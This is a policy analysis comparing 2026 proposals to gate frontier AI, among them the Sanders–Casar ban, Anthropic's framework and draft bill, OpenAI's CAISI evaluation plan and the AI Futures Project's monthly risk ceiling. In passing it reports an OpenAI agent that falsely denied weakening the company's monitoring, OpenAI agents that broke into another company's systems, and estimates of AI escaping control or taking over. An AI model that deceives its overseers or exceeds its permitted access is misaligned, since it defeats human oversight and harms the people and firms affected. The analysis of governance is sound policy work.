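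The bill would ban one category, artificial superintelligence, outright. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. Under this broader definition, a regulator could argue that some of today's frontier models already qualify, and the department would then have to supervise their destruction instead of considering them for a permit.

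The ban also covers "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans. OpenAI reported in October that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring, so the ban, read literally, could cover existing products too. The department would need a test and a failure threshold for each ability.

A pause that ends only when the rules are ready could also last years, because the department would have to hire staff, write the rules and defend them in court. No advanced model could proceed in the meantime.

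### Anthropic's changing proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a narrower veto in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and recommends an authority like the FAA. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release if the risk was unacceptable. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

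The company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, adds details. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one option for enforcement, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports or independent evaluation.
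- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The first three grounds are useful because an official can check them without judging how dangerous the model is. The agency could then stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. Anthropic also suggests safeguards against abuse of this power, such as making the agency go to court.

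In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide.

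Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model has a 10% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon within two years. Under the June option, the agency could treat this as a significant risk of catastrophe and try to stop the model. Under the October draft, the developer could reply that an attack two years away isn't imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes further obstacles to blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

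Under the draft, evaluators would only have to register, and they could certify their own qualifications. The June framework had recommended exploring licences for evaluators and warned that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It had also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The draft would override state laws on frontier safety while leaving out several of those measures.

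*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive afterwards. An Anthropic spokesperson maintained that the draft represented the June proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later agreed to rewrite part of the draft. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

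*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved the proposed gates to an earlier stage. The outline would give the government power to block risky training and would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A release permit would not cover this use, because a company can use a model for its own research without selling it. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day waiting period of this kind.

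### A deadline that can empty a gate

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, recommends requiring the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

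Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed this plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup with the same title as OpenAI's document. Khan concludes that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission "is not really a gate". The deadline weakens the plan further, because the evaluation constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest.

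For example, suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs 30 days to evaluate a model, and the law allows 30 days for each evaluation. The teams could evaluate 24 models a year, which is enough for five developers that each release four. But developers often release models close together to keep up with their rivals. If all five submitted a model in the same week, the teams would finish two evaluations on time, and the other three models could go on sale without being evaluated.

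Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic release. In the example, 60 extra days would be enough for all five models. Developers would wait up to two months longer, but CAISI would still have to answer eventually, unlike the FDA before 1962.

More money would help CAISI only if it could hire the right specialists, most of whom work for the companies it would evaluate. According to Khan, a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects specialist salaries and secure facilities for classified work to be harder to pay for than computing power.

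One advantage of OpenAI's plan is that officials could not use CAISI to keep a competitor's product off the market. Publication would also put pressure on a developer that ignored a serious finding. Khan considers this adequate for most risks, but neither publication nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

### A ceiling on risk

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers four options for slowing development. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another would set rules for how companies use their computing power, for example by reserving 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A third would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

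The group considers the fourth option the best if officials can carry it out well. Several outside assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. The government would average the estimates and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

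That 1% figure is extremely high for a safety standard. The group compares it with the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft of one in a billion per flight hour. It suggests 1% because it assumes that an unregulated transition to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China get ahead.

A monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk unless the number of months is also fixed. If n companies each run a risk r every month for m months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

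1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

Three companies at 1% a month reach a total of 40% after about 17 months. If the ceiling slowed development so much that the transition took three years, the total would be 66%. Keeping it at 40% over three years would require a ceiling of just under 0.5% a month. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, which may also lower the total.

The choice of assessors could matter more than the ceiling. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. The average is about 1.6%, so the company would have to change its plans. If the third assessor had instead been someone who estimated 1.1%, the average would be 0.6%, and the company could carry on. There is no record of past AI takeovers to show which assessor was right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors, and that rules on computing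 power are harder to manipulate because auditors can measure it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that rules should apply to certain companies rather than to models above some threshold. They suggested choosing the companies by how much they spend on AI research and development. Rules for the company would still apply when a developer improves a model after training or uses it internally for months. But they would exempt a small firm that trains one large model cheaply, which is a disadvantage if that model turns out to be dangerous.

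Recent proposals often combine the two triggers, computing power and money. Anthropic's June framework does, as does SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill would cap the share of computing power these companies may use to develop frontier AI. For a set period after a model last changed, they could sell access to it but not use it to automate their own research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

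These rules don't require anyone to issue permits, because they allow or forbid the same conduct for every large developer. Officials would not have to judge individual models, but they also could not shorten the waiting period for one that is clearly safe.

### Boards, sector regulators, private verifiers and insurers

Eric Bressman, the physician who compared Utah's agreement to granting a medical licence, explored with colleagues in a 2025 medical journal article whether clinical AI should be licensed as doctors are. A professional board can judge whether a system is fit to renew prescriptions, a question on which a federal AI agency would have little to add, and it already has a procedure for complaints. But its members may compete with the applicant. Utah's medical board only advises the state, which limits this conflict of interest but also let the state overrule the board's safety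 concerns.

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would divide the decision between the states and the FDA. An AI system could prescribe drugs only if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it. The FDA would judge the product, and the state would decide whether software may prescribe at all.

Private organisations could do the testing under government supervision. Amodei mentions this as an alternative to a government evaluator and calls it "regulatory markets". Private firms may grow faster than an agency and pay better, but their income comes from the companies they judge. Anthropic's June framework suggests paying them from a common fund and assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Khan doubts that such a market is necessary, since only about five frontier laboratories need testing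 and the government could test them directly. Testing thousands of companies that run agents would be a better reason to create one.

An insurer can act as a permit issuer if the law requires cover, because refusing to insure a company then stops it from operating. This could suit ordinary errors by agents, where an insurer can learn from many small claims. It suits frontier models less well, because no insurer could pay for the worst harms, and a company that has never caused a disaster has no past claims an insurer could use to set the premium.

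### The main proposals compared

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | OpenAI's blueprint | AI Futures Project's risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Advanced" AI, as the secretary defines it | Large developers, by computing power and money | An imminent risk from a frontier model | Release of one of the most capable models | A frontier company's continuing work |
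| Who decides | Department of AI | An agency, possibly through a court | A federal judge | The developer | The government |
| Evidence | Development plans and access to facilities | Company reports and an independent evaluation | The Commerce Department's own case | CAISI's evaluation | Average of outside estimates |
| Deadline | None in the official summary | Evaluations begin within six months of the law | 72 hours for evaluators to report imminent danger | Set by law; the developer may release if CAISI misses it | Assessment for each period |
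| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, on listed grounds | Yes, for imminent and very large harm | No | Yes, above the ceiling |
| Appeal | None in the official summary | Fast-track court review | A court decides from the start | Unnecessary, as CAISI cannot refuse | Left open |

No proposal in the table creates a public body to issue permits for individual actions. A company with a release permit could still let its agents make payments or delete files under its own rules.

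### Capture by large firms

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture means that companies come to control the rules meant to control them. The suspicion is reasonable because the two largest industry proposals come from companies that already have the staff to comply.

High thresholds answer part of this objection. A start-up that spends $20 million a year would have no duties under Anthropic's June framework. But Khan points out that audits and evaluations still burden a company when it grows into the top tier. A firm that raised its research budget from $900 million to $1.1 billion would face all the duties at once. Congress could phase them in, as the FRONTIER Act would to some extent. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules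 for advanced AI* (2026), that bill sets different requirements for developers of different sizes.

Even with thresholds, companies can shape the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the industry, and Khan warns that whoever defines a dangerous ability largely determines what the law requires. CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision itself. It would also need conflict-of-interest rules for staff who move between CAISI and the laboratories.

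Capture can also make a gate too easy to pass. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as they could under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators have a reason to offer what Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI calls "the least bothersome audits". A government evaluator avoids this particular problem.

### Political misuse and free speech

A government that can refuse a permit can use that power against a company it dislikes. This concern became concrete in June, when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of an export-licence rule with no published standard. Hashim sees the October draft as the work of a company that now mainly wants protection from the executive branch.

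Anthropic's June framework offers a better balance than the October draft. In one version of the framework, the agency could act only on listed grounds and would have to treat equally capable models alike. It could impose an urgent restriction, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This time limit would have forced the government to defend the Fable 5 licence rule in court or let it lapse. The October draft puts the court process first, which protects developers but could let a dangerous model spread during the proceedings.

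The AI Futures Project notes that its risk ceiling is more open to abuse than its other options, because nobody can prove that an assessor's estimate was biased. A cap on computing power is cruder and less flexible, but it applies equally to every large company, so officials could not easily aim it at a single one.

Free speech law raises a separate problem in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of any requirement to get permission before publishing. This could affect permits for releasing model weights, which are data, or the code that runs them, which is text. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the encryption code in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* was protected speech and ruled against an export licence requirement for it. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling settled little.

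The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and the courts to review the decision promptly. A release permit with a short deadline and court review would have a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge than an open-ended pause. Permits for actions raise fewer free-speech difficulties, since transferring money or deleting a database is conduct, and a general law can regulate it even if an agent requests it in words.

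### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it or see what people do with their copies. Khan notes that OpenAI's rules on reporting incidents would therefore miss much of the harm from such models.

The usual proposal for open-weight models is to test them before release, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. A model would fail if it were safe only because the software around it blocks dangerous requests. This testing requirement would be a heavy burden for researchers and small companies that rely on open models, so it makes sense only for models with abilities that are dangerous in themselves.

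Foreign open-weight models are harder to control. An American law could stop companies in the United States from selling access to an unapproved Chinese model, but it could not erase copies abroad. Banks, pharmacies and other institutions could still demand an action permit, whichever model an agent runs on. This would protect only the institutions that check, and it would not stop an attacker from using the model to plan a crime offline.

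### Foreign competitors

President Trump made the main argument against a pause when he said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." If American companies wait for permits and Chinese ones don't, the United States might lose its lead without making the world safer.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could accept a limited delay. It estimates the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. American companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. If China came close to catching up, the United States could speed up again.

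These estimates are uncertain, and they support some proposals more than others. A 60- to 90-day wait fits easily within a year. The Sanders–Casar pause might last longer, since a new department could take more than a year to write its rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek an international ban on superintelligence. An agreement with China would remove much of the problem, but the pause would begin without one. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

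Release permits have a smaller effect on this race than training permits do. A developer waiting for permission to sell a model can keep improving the next one, unless the law also limits internal use.

### Public opinion

Surveys have found broad support for testing AI before people use it. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, about eight in ten respondents favoured requiring AI to pass a test before it is used to make important decisions about people, for example in health care or hiring. About three-quarters of Republicans were in favour.

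In a Gallup survey in April and May 2025, 80% of American adults preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. The institute campaigns for such limits.

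The questions measure different things. The Maryland question comes closest to describing an operating licence, while the Future of Life Institute's answer combines people who want approval with people who want a ban. Support could fall if respondents were told about a specific drawback, such as a six-month wait for a medical tool, or which agency would decide. All three surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's views.

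### Prospects in the Congress that convenes in January 2027

Bills that have not become law by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. This applies to the Sanders–Casar bill and to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) support. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

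Parekh notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January. This improves the chances of the Sanders–Casar bill, which the Associated Press said faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress (*Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence*, via Fortune, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the party's agenda, but Wilkins reports that it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill. The party was already divided in June, when a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft (*Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, Roll Call, 2026).

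A permit law needs Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has rejected recent calls for more oversight. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

A narrower power to stop dangerous models has better prospects than a new department. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).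 The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also published a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would be well placed to advance it if she became chair.

The hardest bargaining may be over state laws. The Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's October draft would all override some of them, which gives companies a reason to accept federal rules. Khan warns that Congress could abolish working state rules years before a federal evaluator is ready. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until the federal agency has begun the corresponding work.

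Besides SB 27, California legislators introduced a second frontier AI bill, the ASSURE Act, on 8 December. SB 27's limits would take effect on 1 April 2027, probably sooner than Congress could pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it.
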